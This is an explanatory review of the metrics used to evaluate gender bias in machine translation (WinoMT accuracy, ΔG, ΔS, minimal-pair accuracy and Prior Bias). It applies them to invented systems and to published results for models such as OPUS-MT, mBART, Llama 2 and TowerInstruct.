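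Some of the errors in 2019 came from the scoring software. Stanovsky and colleagues asked native speakers to label the gender of the noun in 100 translations for each system and language. The software's labels matched theirs 87% of the time on average, while the speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time. This check supports the software's gender labels but does not show how the systems selected gendered forms.

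The software also fails to find any gender in some translations, and WinoMT counts these as errors. Kocmi and colleagues found that this affected about 13% of masculine and feminine sentences in Russian, but less than 2% in Czech, German and Polish. Every system in their study scored below 50% in Russian. A score below 50% therefore does not mean that a system chooses the wrong gender more often than the right one.

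Gaps in the target language's vocabulary can also cause errors. Spanish *sastre* ("tailor") has no feminine form, and Kocmi and colleagues found 16 occupation nouns in WinoMT, including "mechanic" and "surgeon", for which a major Polish dictionary lists no feminine. They accepted the masculine noun preceded by *pani* ("Mrs") as a correct feminine translation, but systems rarely produced one.

### Four invented systems

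Manna and colleagues object that accuracy, like a single correct translation, does not show whether a system used the pronoun. A system that ignored pronouns and used a fixed gender for each noun would give "mechanic" the same gender in a sentence with "he" and in an otherwise identical sentence with "she", so one translation would be right and the other wrong. If a test included both versions of every sentence, the system would score exactly 50%, whichever genders it used.

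A system can therefore get half the marks without using the cue. Every correct translation also counts equally, whether the system used the pronoun to choose the form or its statistical default happened to match the pronoun, so the total score does not distinguish the two cases.

The table applies the three scores to four invented systems. The test has equal numbers of stereotypically male and female occupations, and every sentence appears once with "he" and once with "she". The software detects every gender correctly, and the figures for the coin-flipping system are its long-run averages.

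| Invented system | Accuracy | ΔG on accuracy | ΔG on F1 | ΔS on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50% | 100 | 67 | 0 |
| Always stereotypical | 50% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Coin-flipping | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue-following | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The always-masculine system has no stereotype gap because it does equally well on male mechanics, who count as pro-stereotypical, and male nurses, who count as anti-stereotypical. The always-stereotypical system has no masculine-feminine gap because it gets half the men and half the women right. The coin-flipping system has neither gap, even though it never uses the pronoun.

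Accuracy well above 50% on such a test shows that the pronoun affects some translations, since a system that ignored it could not score that high except by luck. A score of 70% would mean that at least 40% of the pairs were right in both versions. But the score doesn't show which correct translations depended on the cue. A system that follows the pronoun in a random half of the sentences and flips a coin in the rest would score 50% + 25% = 75%, with no gaps, and a third of its correct translations would be luck.

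Even a perfect score would not prove that the system had linked the pronoun to the right person. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, note that a system can score well by giving both people in the sentence the pronoun's gender.

An overall average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Manna and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2 with TowerInstruct, a version further trained on translation and on following instructions. In Italian, TowerInstruct was more accurate overall (58.6% against 48.9%) and much more accurate on feminine sentences (52.0% against 23.3%), but less accurate on masculine sentences (72.9% against 80.8%).

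### The 240 sentences with "they"

Unlike the idealised test, WinoMT includes 240 neutral sentences with "they". If a system translates one of them into Italian with a masculine or feminine noun, its output cannot match the neutral label.

The published Italian results fit a scoring method that counts all 240 as errors. For OPUS-MT, one of the encoder-decoder models that Manna and colleagues tested, the calculation is:

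(0.701 × 1,826 + 0.206 × 1,822) / 3,888 = 42.6%

The overall score is the number of correct masculine and feminine translations divided by a total that includes the sentences with "they". The result matches the published figure, and would be 45.4% without those sentences. The same calculation reproduces the overall scores of all six models in the two papers.

The calculation uses the totals that Stanovsky and colleagues published, 1,826 masculine and 1,822 feminine sentences. The columns of their table add up to 1,822 masculine and 1,826 feminine, but with those counts four of the six results would be 0.1 points too low, so the error is probably in the columns.

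| Model | Masculine | Feminine | Published overall | Calculated, "they" as errors | Calculated, "they" left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 70.1% | 20.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 45.4% |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6% | 41.8% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 60.7% |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 48.9% | 48.9% | 52.1% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 50.5% |
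| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 62.5% |

This inference rests on the published percentages, not the scoring code. If it is right, a system that handled every "he" and "she" correctly would score only 93.8% (3,648 / 3,888), and one that made every noun masculine would score about 47%. The second score is higher than OPUS-MT's 42.6% and almost the same as TowerBase's 47.4%. OPUS-MT can score lower than a system that ignores pronouns because it uses feminine forms for some men and produces some nouns whose gender the software cannot detect.

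The ceiling applies only to overall accuracy. The instructions for Stanovsky and colleagues' code give separate commands for the full set and the two stereotype subsets. The sentences with "they" are among the 720 that *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) counts in neither subset, so they do not affect ΔS. Kocmi and colleagues left these sentences out for Czech and Polish, which have no neutral form for occupation nouns, so scores in those languages have no such ceiling.

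The sentences with "they" can also distort ΔG when researchers compute it from F1. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (Choubey, Currey and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two hypothetical models that are equally accurate on men and women. One translates every neutral sentence as masculine, and the other translates half as masculine and half as feminine. The model that always defaults to the masculine gets the lower ΔG because its extra masculine nouns reduce its masculine precision.

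If both models translate every sentence with "he" or "she" correctly, the model with the masculine default has a masculine F1 of 93.8% and a feminine F1 of 100%. Its ΔG is therefore −6.2, which is usually taken to mean that a model favours women. The other model's ΔG is almost exactly zero.

The same effect could explain some negative gaps in published results. Naik and colleagues trained an English-Spanish system further, partly on sentences that appeared in both masculine and feminine forms. In their best system, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 78.8% and ΔG fell from 18.3 to −4.5. But a system that translated 84% of both masculine and feminine sentences correctly, and translated every "they" sentence as masculine, would also have an accuracy of 78.8%, with a ΔG of about −5.2. The negative gap is therefore weak evidence that the retrained system translated feminine sentences more accurately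 than masculine ones.

Choubey and colleagues proposed also reporting the gap in recall, ΔR, which leaves out the neutral sentences and does not depend on precision. *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2023) reports an average ΔG of 9.0 and an average ΔR of 29.3 for NLLB-200 across ten languages. The paper defines ΔG as a difference in accuracy, which would make it identical to ΔR, so its ΔG figures are presumably differences in F1. A reader who saw only ΔG would greatly underestimate how much more often the model got men right than women.

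### Why a small stereotype gap can mislead

A strong masculine default can hide stereotypes. Saunders and Byrne found a stereotype gap of only 2.0 points in their English-Spanish system, compared with 15.0 to 23.2 points in the commercial systems. Their system produced more than six masculine nouns for every feminine one, so it got about half of each stereotype subset right, much like the always-masculine system in the table. Saunders and Byrne recommend reading ΔS together with ΔG and the ratio of masculine to feminine translations.

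Kocmi and colleagues' results include a similar case among the 14 systems translating into Polish. The zlabs-nlp system had a stereotype gap of 4.3 points, while the others' gaps ranged from 21.3 to 35.1. It also had the lowest accuracy (46.1%) and the largest masculine-feminine gap (50.3 points).

For the same reason, the stereotype gap can grow when a system starts using cues. Suppose the always-masculine system learns to translate nurses and other stereotypically female occupations as feminine when the pronoun is "she", but still makes mechanics and other stereotypically male occupations masculine every time. Its accuracy on the balanced test rises from 50% to 75%, and every new correct translation depends on the pronoun. But all the improvement is in the pro-stereotypical sentences, so ΔS rises from 0 to 50.

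Lee and colleagues compared seven versions of three multilingual models. The versions that translated better in general had higher gender accuracy (a correlation of 0.98) and smaller masculine-feminine gaps, but larger stereotype gaps (a correlation of 0.91). They conclude that better models rely more on stereotypes and less on context. The averages would also fit another explanation, that better models have a weaker masculine default and use feminine cues mainly where the stereotype agrees.

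### What the gaps can establish

Rudinger and colleagues, who wrote the Winogender sentences, warned that a test of this kind can reveal gender bias but cannot prove that a system is free of it. Saunders and colleagues give the same warning about WinoMT. The invented systems show why. A gap of zero can come from a system that follows the cue, flips a coin or has a bias that the particular score misses. A clear gap rules out both perfect cue-following and coin-flipping.

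Every stereotype gap that Stanovsky and colleagues reported in 2019 was larger than chance alone is likely to produce. With 1,584 sentences in each subset, a coin-flipping system would have a gap within about 3.5 points of zero 95% of the time. Part of a gap may still come from the target language, as with the Polish occupation nouns that lack a usual feminine form.

Results from smaller tests need more caution. Kappl's German version has only 121 sentences in each subset, so the corresponding range is about 13 points either way. GPT-4o-mini's stereotype gap of −15.5 in Russian, which Kappl describes as a strong bias against the stereotype, is only slightly outside that range.

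Averages are also practical for comparing many systems, since the scoring needs no human translations or access to a system's internal workings. Kocmi and colleagues scored 23 systems from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, with up to four target languages each. The stereotype gap was positive in every case, meaning that accuracy was higher when the person's gender matched the stereotype. CUNI-DocTransformer, a Czech system trained on whole documents instead of separate sentences, had the most accurate result. It got 83.6% of the genders right and had a masculine-feminine gap of only 2.2 points, but its stereotype gap was still 22.7 points.

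## Minimal pairs: changing only the pronoun

Changing the pronoun and translating the sentence again can show whether a correct translation depended on the pronoun. Two source sentences that differ only in the gender cue form a minimal pair. In 2025, Manna and colleagues built such pairs from WinoMT and used them to define Minimal Pair Accuracy (MPA), the share of pairs in which the translated occupation noun has the right gender in both versions.

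The pairs come from WinoMT's two stereotype subsets. The pro-stereotypical subset contains "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful", and the anti-stereotypical subset contains the same sentence with "he". The published percentages are consistent with 1,584 pairs, the number of sentences in each subset.

A system that makes "housekeeper" feminine both times still gets half the marks for accuracy, but none for MPA.

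### The four possible outcomes

If the translated noun is always either masculine or feminine, a pair can turn out in four ways.

| Outcome | Noun with "he" | Noun with "she" | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | masculine | feminine | 2 |
| Masculine twice | masculine | masculine | 1 |
| Feminine twice | feminine | feminine | 1 |
| Reversed | feminine | masculine | 0 |

Only pairs that follow the cue count towards MPA. The next table shows how the four invented systems from the previous section would score, with long-run averages for the coin-flipping system.

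| Invented system | Follows the cue (MPA) | Masculine twice | Feminine twice | Reversed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always stereotypical | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Coin-flipping | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Cue-following | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Like accuracy, MPA separates the cue-following system from the other three, but it also gives zero to the two systems that use a fixed gender for each noun. The coin-flipping system still gets 25%, because it has a 1/2 chance of being right in each version, and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

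A weighted coin scores lower than a fair one. If it comes up masculine 85% of the time, whatever the pronoun, it gives a masculine noun with "he" and a feminine noun with "she" in about 13% of pairs (0.85 × 0.15). An MPA of 13% could therefore come from a system that never uses the pronoun.

If a system ignores the pronoun and chooses a feminine noun 15% of the time, the chance of a reversed pair, with a feminine noun for "he" and a masculine noun for "she", is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 13%. This is the same as the chance of a correct pair. Any system that ignores the pronoun should produce about as many reversed pairs as correct ones, regardless of how often it chooses feminine nouns. If correct pairs clearly outnumber reversed pairs, the pronoun is affecting the output in the right direction.

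Translation systems don't usually choose forms at random, but the effect can be similar when a network assigns two forms almost equal probability. Any small change to the sentence may then switch the choice in either direction. For this reason, researchers should report the share of reversed pairs alongside MPA. The published tables give only MPA, but readers can calculate an upper limit for the reversed pairs from the accuracy figures.

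### Six models tested on Italian

Manna and colleagues have published English-Italian results for six models. The 2025 paper covers three encoder-decoder models:

- OPUS-MT translates only from English into Italian. It is the smallest of the three, with six layers of processing in the encoder and six in the decoder, and its developers trained it on sentences paired with their translations.
- NLLB-200 covers 200 languages. The researchers used a compact version with 600 million parameters and 12 layers on each side.
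- mBART also handles many languages and has the same number of layers as NLLB-200. Its developers first trained it to restore deliberately corrupted text in single languages, and only later to translate.

In 2026, Manna and colleagues added three decoder-only models, each with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further to predict text, using both paired translations and text in single languages. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of instructions and good responses, mostly for translation tasks.

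| Model | Pro-stereotypical accuracy | Anti-stereotypical accuracy | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 55.7% | 34.2% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 74.9% | 47.3% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 76.6% | 54.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 64.8% | 40.1% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 65.2% | 36.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.9% | 49.7% | 36.7% |

Even the best model, mBART, got both versions right in fewer than four pairs out of ten. The decoder-only models did not do better as a group, although they have more than ten times as many parameters as NLLB-200. This comparison can't show whether the decoder-only design is a disadvantage, because the two groups also differ in training data and in how much of their training was on translation.

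All six models are small by current standards, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Their scores are for translation into Italian and don't represent machine translation in general at the end of 2026.

### How far the averages already fix the score

MPA can never be higher than the accuracy on either subset, because every successful pair needs a correct translation from both. It is lower than accuracy for every model in the table, and Manna and colleagues take this as confirmation that models often produce the right gender without relying on the cue. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on how low MPA is, not just on its being lower than accuracy.

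The two accuracy figures also set a minimum. mBART got 23.4% of the pro-stereotypical sentences wrong and 46.0% of the anti-stereotypical ones. If all these errors fell in different pairs, they would spoil 69.4% of the pairs and leave 30.6% right in both versions. If they overlapped, fewer pairs would be spoiled. In general:

pro + anti − 100% ≤ MPA ≤ the lower of pro and anti

Here "pro" and "anti" are the accuracies on the two subsets, and the lower bound is zero if the left-hand side is negative. For mBART, these accuracies alone limit MPA to between 30.6% and 54.0%. The actual figure, 38.5%, is in the lower part of that range.

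The same arithmetic gives the share of pairs in which neither version is right. Adding the two accuracies counts each fully correct pair twice and each half-correct pair once. Since all the pairs add up to 100%:

neither right = MPA − (pro + anti − 100%)

The table applies both formulas to the published figures.

| Model | Possible range of MPA | Both right (MPA) | Exactly one right | Neither right |
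|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 0–34.2% | 6.1% | 77.7% | 16.2% |
| NLLB-200 | 22.2–47.3% | 30.2% | 61.8% | 8.0% |
| mBART | 30.6–54.0% | 38.5% | 53.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2 | 4.9–40.1% | 13.1% | 78.7% | 8.2% |
| TowerBase | 1.8–36.6% | 12.3% | 77.2% | 10.5% |
| TowerInstruct | 25.6–49.7% | 36.7% | 52.2% | 11.1% |

Every model got exactly one version right in more than half the pairs. In most of these pairs, the noun probably kept the same gender when the pronoun changed. In the others, the scoring software found no gender in one of the two translations.

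For every 100 pairs, or 200 sentences, mBART produced about 131 correct translations, of which 77 came from pairs it got right in both versions and 54 from pairs it got right in only one. OPUS-MT produced about 90, but only 12 came from pairs it got right in both versions. Most of OPUS-MT's correct translations therefore give no evidence that the pronoun made a difference.

A reversed pair is wrong in both versions, so the share of reversed pairs can't exceed the figure in the last column. Llama 2 has an MPA of 13.1%, about what the weighted coin would score, but at most 8.2% of its pairs are reversed. The coin would produce equal numbers of correct and reversed pairs, so "he" and "she" seem to have some effect on Llama 2's choices. The evidence is much weaker for TowerBase, which has an MPA of 12.3% and at most 10.5% reversed pairs. For OPUS-MT, the limit of 16.2% is higher than the MPA,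 so the published figures don't rule out that its few successes were luck. Counting reversed pairs directly would settle the question, since some pairs are in the last column only because the software found no gender.

For mBART, NLLB-200 and TowerInstruct, luck is not a plausible explanation. Their successful pairs outnumber any reversed ones by at least three to one.

### Success by type of occupation

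Manna and colleagues also divide the successful pairs by the gender usually associated with the occupation. For OPUS-MT, 82.3% of these pairs involve stereotypically female occupations ("Pro-F") and 17.7% involve stereotypically male ones ("Pro-M").

The second figure means that 17.7% of the pairs OPUS-MT handled correctly, which were only 6.1% of all pairs, involved male-dominated occupations. It does not mean that the model handled 17.7% of the pairs with such occupations correctly. A model that succeeded in one pair of each kind and failed in all the rest would still have an even split of 50% and 50%.

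To convert the shares into success rates, one needs to know how many pairs there are of each kind. In both subsets, each model's overall accuracy is midway between its masculine and feminine accuracy, apart from rounding, so there must be equal numbers of male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. Each kind therefore makes up half the pairs, and

success rate for one kind = 2 × MPA × that kind's share of the successes

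For OPUS-MT on male-dominated occupations, this is 2 × 6.1% × 17.7%, so the model produced *il* with "he" and *la* with "she" (or the equivalent endings) for about 2% of these pairs.

The published accuracies for each pronoun make it possible to work out which version was right in the remaining pairs. For example, mBART was right in 92.2% of sentences that combined "he" with a male-dominated occupation. Since 29.3% of those pairs were right in both versions, another 62.9% were right only with "he". The next two tables give the results for all six models, rounded to whole numbers, so some rows do not add up to 100%.

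For male-dominated occupations such as "mechanic":

| Model | Both right | Only "he" right | Only "she" right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 2% | 75% | 7% | 16% |
| NLLB-200 | 19% | 69% | 6% | 7% |
| mBART | 29% | 63% | 7% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | 7% | 83% | 3% | 7% |
| TowerBase | 6% | 83% | 3% | 9% |
| TowerInstruct | 36% | 50% | 4% | 9% |

For female-dominated occupations such as "librarian":

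| Model | Both right | Only "he" right | Only "she" right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 10% | 49% | 24% | 17% |
| NLLB-200 | 42% | 29% | 21% | 9% |
| mBART | 48% | 24% | 13% | 15% |
| Llama 2 | 19% | 51% | 20% | 10% |
| TowerBase | 19% | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| TowerInstruct | 37% | 21% | 28% | 13% |

Five of the six models did much better on female-dominated occupations, as the simple model of priors and cues would predict. In that model, a pair succeeds only if the cue is stronger than the prior, whichever gender the prior favours, and the masculine default strengthens the prior for "mechanic" but weakens it for "nurse".

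The failures also point to a masculine default. On male-dominated occupations, nearly all the half-correct pairs were right only with "he", which either a default or a stereotype could explain. But on female-dominated occupations, five of the six models were also more often right only with "he", whereas a system with stereotypes but no default should mostly be right only with "she".

None of the three encoder-decoder models produced *la meccanica* for a mechanic called "she". This feminine form may be especially hard for a model to produce, because only 3.2% of US mechanics were women in 2024 and *meccanica* more often means the science of mechanics. But the pattern is not limited to this noun or to Italian. *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models* (Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica, 2026) tested OPUS-MT and mBART on Ukrainian and found the bias strongest when the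 English described a woman in a stereotypically male occupation.

When the averages are split in this way, counting pairs may add little information. For mBART and male-dominated occupations, accuracy was 92.2% with "he" and 35.9% with "she", so the share of pairs with both sentences correct had to be between 28.1% and 35.9%, and it was 29.3%. Counting pairs adds more information for female-dominated occupations, where mBART's share could have been anywhere from 32.9% to 61.0%.

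### What further training changed

Llama 2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct are three stages of the same model, so they allow a closer comparison than unrelated models would. The table shows their accuracy for each combination of pronoun and occupation.

| Pronoun and usual gender of the occupation | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he", male occupation | 90.2% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
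| "he", female occupation | 70.2% | 64.7% | 58.4% |
| "she", female occupation | 39.5% | 41.9% | 65.4% |
| "she", male occupation | 9.9% | 8.4% | 40.9% |

Further pretraining on translation data did not help with gender. MPA fell slightly, from 13.1% to 12.3%, a difference of about a dozen pairs, and accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 40.1% to 36.6%. Manna and colleagues point out that the same training had improved the model's translations in general. A model can therefore get better at translation without getting better at using gender cues.

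Instruction tuning tripled MPA to 36.7% and raised the success rate on male-dominated occupations from 6% to 36%. Accuracy with "she" rose by 32.5 points for male-dominated occupations and 23.5 points for female-dominated ones, while accuracy with "he" fell by 2.0 and 6.3 points, respectively.

The gain may have occurred because TowerInstruct responds more strongly to the pronoun, or because its masculine default is weaker and the same response is now enough to change the noun. MPA cannot distinguish between these explanations because it depends only on whether the response to the pronoun is stronger than the default. A separate test, which Manna and colleagues call Prior Bias, replaces the gendered pronoun with "they" and suggests that the default did weaken.

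TowerInstruct is the only model whose successes are evenly split between the two kinds of occupation (50.4% and 49.6%). Manna and colleagues see this as support for a shift away from the masculine default, but the failed pairs show that the shift is incomplete. On male-dominated occupations, the model was right only with "he" in 50% of pairs and only with "she" in 4%. If equally strong stereotypes were the only cause of these failures, female-dominated occupations would show the reverse, about 4% and 50%. Instead, the model was right only with "he" in 21% of those pairs and only with "she" in 28%.

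The researchers acknowledge that it is also unclear which part of the instruction tuning helped. They gave Llama 2 and TowerBase a plain instruction to translate, but put the same instruction in a chat format for TowerInstruct because its developers had trained it that way. This difference probably matters little, but the study did not test its effect.

mBART, with far fewer parameters, still had a slightly higher MPA than TowerInstruct. The two models reached similar totals in different ways. mBART was better on female-dominated occupations (48% against 37%) and TowerInstruct on male-dominated ones (36% against 29%). A single MPA figure hides this difference, much as a single accuracy figure would.

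### When a failed pair hides a response to the cue

A pair can fail even though the pronoun had an effect. As in the worked example with "mechanic", "she" may make the feminine form more likely without changing the output. MPA counts such a pair as a failure, just as it would if the pronoun had no effect.

Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, had OPUS-MT translate "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair" into Spanish 128 times, choosing words at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely translation. The mechanic was a woman in 43 of the 128 translations, but never when the sentence had "he" or "they" instead of "she". The pronoun clearly affected the output, but even with "she" the masculine form was about twice as common, so the most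 likely translation would probably be masculine for both "he" and "she". "She" had a similar effect in French and Ukrainian, but in Russian the model never produced a feminine form.

A low MPA therefore shows that the pronoun often failed to determine the noun's gender, though it may still have influenced the model. Answering the question in the title of the 2025 paper *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* requires evidence from the model's internals or probabilities as well as its translations.

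A translation can also preserve the pronoun's gender in one place and fail to apply it in another. Xu and Mendes (2026), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, checked by hand how four systems translated 120 anti-stereotypical WinoMT sentences into European Portuguese. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, preserved the pronoun's gender in 116 sentences, for example by using *ela* ("she") or a feminine adjective, but gave the occupation noun the right gender in only 62. So in at least 54 sentences, the translation kept the pronoun's gender but gave the noun the opposite one.

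Some pairs fail for reasons that have little to do with the pronoun or the prior. Italian *l'assistente* ("the assistant") is the same for a man and a woman, so a system that uses it in both versions is correct, but the pair does not count as a success. *Rethinking Gender Annotation for Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove, 2026) found that 11% to 12% of the translated nouns in a hand-checked sample had no visible gender, so even a system that always uses the cue may be unable to reach an MPA of 100%.

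### When a successful pair proves too little

Conversely, a pair can succeed even if the system hasn't worked out whom the pronoun refers to. The shortcut that Saunders and colleagues described for accuracy, giving both people the pronoun's gender, also works for MPA. In "The lawyer yelled at the hairdresser because she was mad", it makes both people women, and when "she" is changed to "he", it makes them both men. WinoMT scores only the lawyer, whose gender is right both times, so a system that always took this shortcut could have an MPA of 100%.

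Such a system uses the pronoun, so its score is not due to luck, unlike the coin-flipping system's. But it skips the first step of the task, deciding who "she" is. Reversed pairs don't reveal this problem, because the system would not produce any. To detect it, a test must also check the other person in the sentence, whom the pronoun does not describe.

The sentence about the analyst and the librarian, a successful pair for all three encoder-decoder models, gives a small hint that this can happen. In mBART's translation, the phrase for the analyst changed along with the one for the librarian. The version with "she" has *l'analista*, which does not show gender, but the version with "he" has *il analista*, which is ungrammatical but unmistakably masculine. The pronoun refers to the librarian in both versions, so changing it should not have affected the analyst's gender. An MPA score would not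 reveal this error, though one sentence cannot show how often it occurs.

### The missing results for newer models

No MPA results appear to have been published for the strongest language models of 2026. Studies of more recent models don't report what happens when only the pronoun changes. *HALF* (2025) tests the fairness of language models including Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, and gives average scores for each type of task. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) includes GPT-5 but tests translation from Basque, which has no separate words for "he" and "she" to swap.

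Accuracy figures can still narrow down a newer model's MPA. Xu and Mendes found that ChatGPT-4o gave the occupation noun the right gender in 55% of its Portuguese translations and DeepSeek-V3 in 51.7%, compared with 67.5% for Google Translate and 58.3% for DeepL. All 120 of their sentences were anti-stereotypical, so they had no stereotypical versions to complete the pairs. But a pair fails if its anti-stereotypical half is wrong, so ChatGPT-4o's MPA on those sentences could not have been above 55%, however well it did on the other half. Both language models are now well behind the leading ones, and 120 sentences is a small sample.

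Staliūnaitė and colleagues report much higher accuracy for Tower+, a 9-billion-parameter translation model from 2025. It got 86.9% of WinoMT's masculine and feminine sentences right in Spanish. If these were equally divided between the two versions of each sentence, the MPA must be between about 74% (2 × 86.9% − 100%) and 86.9%. Even the lower figure is almost twice mBART's score in Italian.

However, the target language accounts for part of that difference. By the same calculation, OPUS-MT's accuracy of 68.0% in Spanish implies an MPA of at least 36%, compared with the 6.1% that Manna and colleagues measured in Italian. OPUS-MT uses a separately trained network for each pair of languages, so the Spanish and Italian figures come from different models. In Russian, where speakers often use a masculine job title for a woman, Tower+ was right in only 51.4% of sentences, so its MPA there could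 be anywhere from 3% to 51%. The range of possible MPAs is widest when accuracy is near 50% and narrows as accuracy rises.

Besides the two ChatGPT errors from September 2025, Manna and colleagues published one from March, when ChatGPT translated the same male housekeeper as *la governante*. These are single outputs, and the researchers do not report what ChatGPT produced with "she", so the examples are not a test of minimal pairs. "Housekeeper" is also an awkward example in Italian because the masculine *il governante* normally means a ruler, so a correct translation would need a different noun, such as *il domestico*. The examples show that ChatGPT could still contradict an explicit cue in 2025, but not how often it did.

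## Measuring the default when the source gives no cue

Manna and colleagues (2026) measured which gender a system defaults to when the source sentence has no gendered pronoun. They removed the gendered pronouns from WinoMT and counted the masculine and feminine nouns in the Italian translations. They call the result Prior Bias. Minimal pairs don't measure this default because they test only whether switching between "he" and "she" changes the translated noun.

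### How the measure works

The researchers replaced "he" and "she" with "they" throughout and adjusted the grammar to match. For example, a developer who visits the hairdresser "because he needed to cut his hair" now does so "because they needed to cut their hair". They translated these sentences and used the WinoMT software to find the occupation noun and identify its gender. Neither gender counts as correct, so the score is simply a split. If M nouns are masculine and F are feminine, the masculine share is

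M / (M + F)

The calculation leaves out nouns whose gender the software can't detect.

| Model | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 24.8% |

Further pretraining on translation data left the split between masculine and feminine nouns almost unchanged. Instruction tuning moved it by about ten points, but TowerInstruct still produced three masculine nouns for every feminine one.

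The published figures combine all occupations, so they don't separate the masculine default from stereotypes. Arithmetic can partly separate the two if stereotypically male and female occupations are about equally common among the nouns counted. A model with equally strong stereotypes in both directions and no default would then translate about 50% of the nouns as masculine. Llama 2's figure is 85.3%, so even if it made every male-dominated occupation masculine, it must have done the same for at least 70.6% of the female-dominated ones (2 × 85.3% − 100%). For TowerInstruct, the minimum is 50.4%. Stereotypes alone would not produce these figures, so all three models have a masculine default.

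### Does "they" remove the cue?

"They" can refer to one person or several, so a system might take it to mean the developer and the hairdresser together rather than the developer alone. *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-3 translated "They are a doctor" into Bengali with a plural pronoun, although "a doctor" can only be one person. A plural reading doesn't reveal the developer's gender, but it changes whom the pronoun refers to, so the new sentences may differ from the originals in more than the missing gender.

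"They" is also the pronoun many non-binary people use. Read that way, the sentence does contain information about gender, and neither *lo sviluppatore* nor *la sviluppatrice* is right. Saunders and colleagues took this view when they made their own "they" version of WinoMT in 2020. They counted a translation as correct only if it used a neutral form. Spanish and German have no agreed neutral articles and endings, so they invented placeholders. An ordinary system scored 2.7% in German and 4.2% in Spanish, and it scored above zero only because some sentences contained words like "someone". Manna and colleagues treat nearly the same sentences as having no correct answer.

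*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) tests how models translate "they" from English to French. It covers 62 occupations with 13 sentences for each, in masculine, feminine and inclusive versions. In one inclusive version, a dietitian with "their patients" should become *ce.tte diététicien.ne*, which combines the masculine and feminine forms. When simply told to translate, four language models produced between 0 and 5 detectably inclusive translations out of 806. That total overstates the failure, since 310 of the English sentences contain no cue and so give no reason to use an inclusive form. But even when the instruction asked for unbiased translation and listed the French inclusive forms, the best model produced only 86.

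For these models, "they" rarely prompted a neutral form, so using it is reasonably close to giving no cue. But a masculine noun could still mean that the model's default outweighed a neutral cue. Something similar happens in translation into English, which has a neutral pronoun. *What about em?* (2023) describes a small test in which three commercial systems translated the Danish gender-neutral pronoun *hen* as "he" about 72% of the time and apparently never as "they".

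A useful check would be to compare the "they" sentences with versions that have no pronoun. If the translated noun had the same gender in both, "they" would probably not be influencing it.

A masculine noun also doesn't necessarily mean the system assumed a man. Italian and French traditionally use the masculine for a person of unknown gender, and language models have learned this convention. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, gave six models generic instructions in French. About 28% of the responses used generic masculines when the instruction contained none, and about 79% did when it contained one. Prior Bias doesn't distinguish this convention from an assumption about who does the job.

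### What the percentage leaves out

Prior Bias excludes genderless nouns such as *l'analista*, mistranslations, and nouns that the software failed to find. Manna and colleagues report the exclusion rate for the original WinoMT sentences (9.4% for Llama 2, 10.3% for TowerBase and 12.8% for TowerInstruct) but not for the "they" sentences.

If the rates were the same there, 65.6% of all of TowerInstruct's translations would be visibly masculine, 21.6% visibly feminine and 12.8% undetected. Depending on the true gender of the undetected nouns, the masculine share could be from 65.6% to 78.4%. For Llama 2, the range is 77.3% to 86.7%. The ranges barely overlap, so the missing cases probably don't account for the difference between the models. They could hide a different kind of improvement, though. If a model replaced some masculine nouns with genderless ones, it would be making fewer assumptions,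 but most of the change wouldn't show up in the score.

A larger problem is that counting outputs doesn't measure how strong each preference is. Suppose two models always produce the form they give the higher probability. One gives the masculine form a probability of 55% for every noun, so 100% of its outputs are masculine. The other gives the masculine a probability of 99% for 85 nouns out of 100 and 40% for the other 15, so 85% of its outputs are masculine. The second model looks less biased, although most of its preferences are far stronger.

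The difference matters once a pronoun appears. In the simple model of priors and cues, a 55% preference for the masculine is a log-odds of −0.2 for the feminine form, and a 99% preference is −4.6. If "she" added 0.5 to the log-odds and "he" subtracted 0.5, the first model would get every minimal pair right, for an MPA of 100%. The second would succeed only on the 15 nouns with weak preferences, for an MPA of 15%.

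### Can the two scores diagnose an error?

Manna and colleagues propose using Prior Bias together with MPA to tell whether errors come from ignored cues, default assumptions or both. The two scores measure different things, but they can't show where the errors come from.

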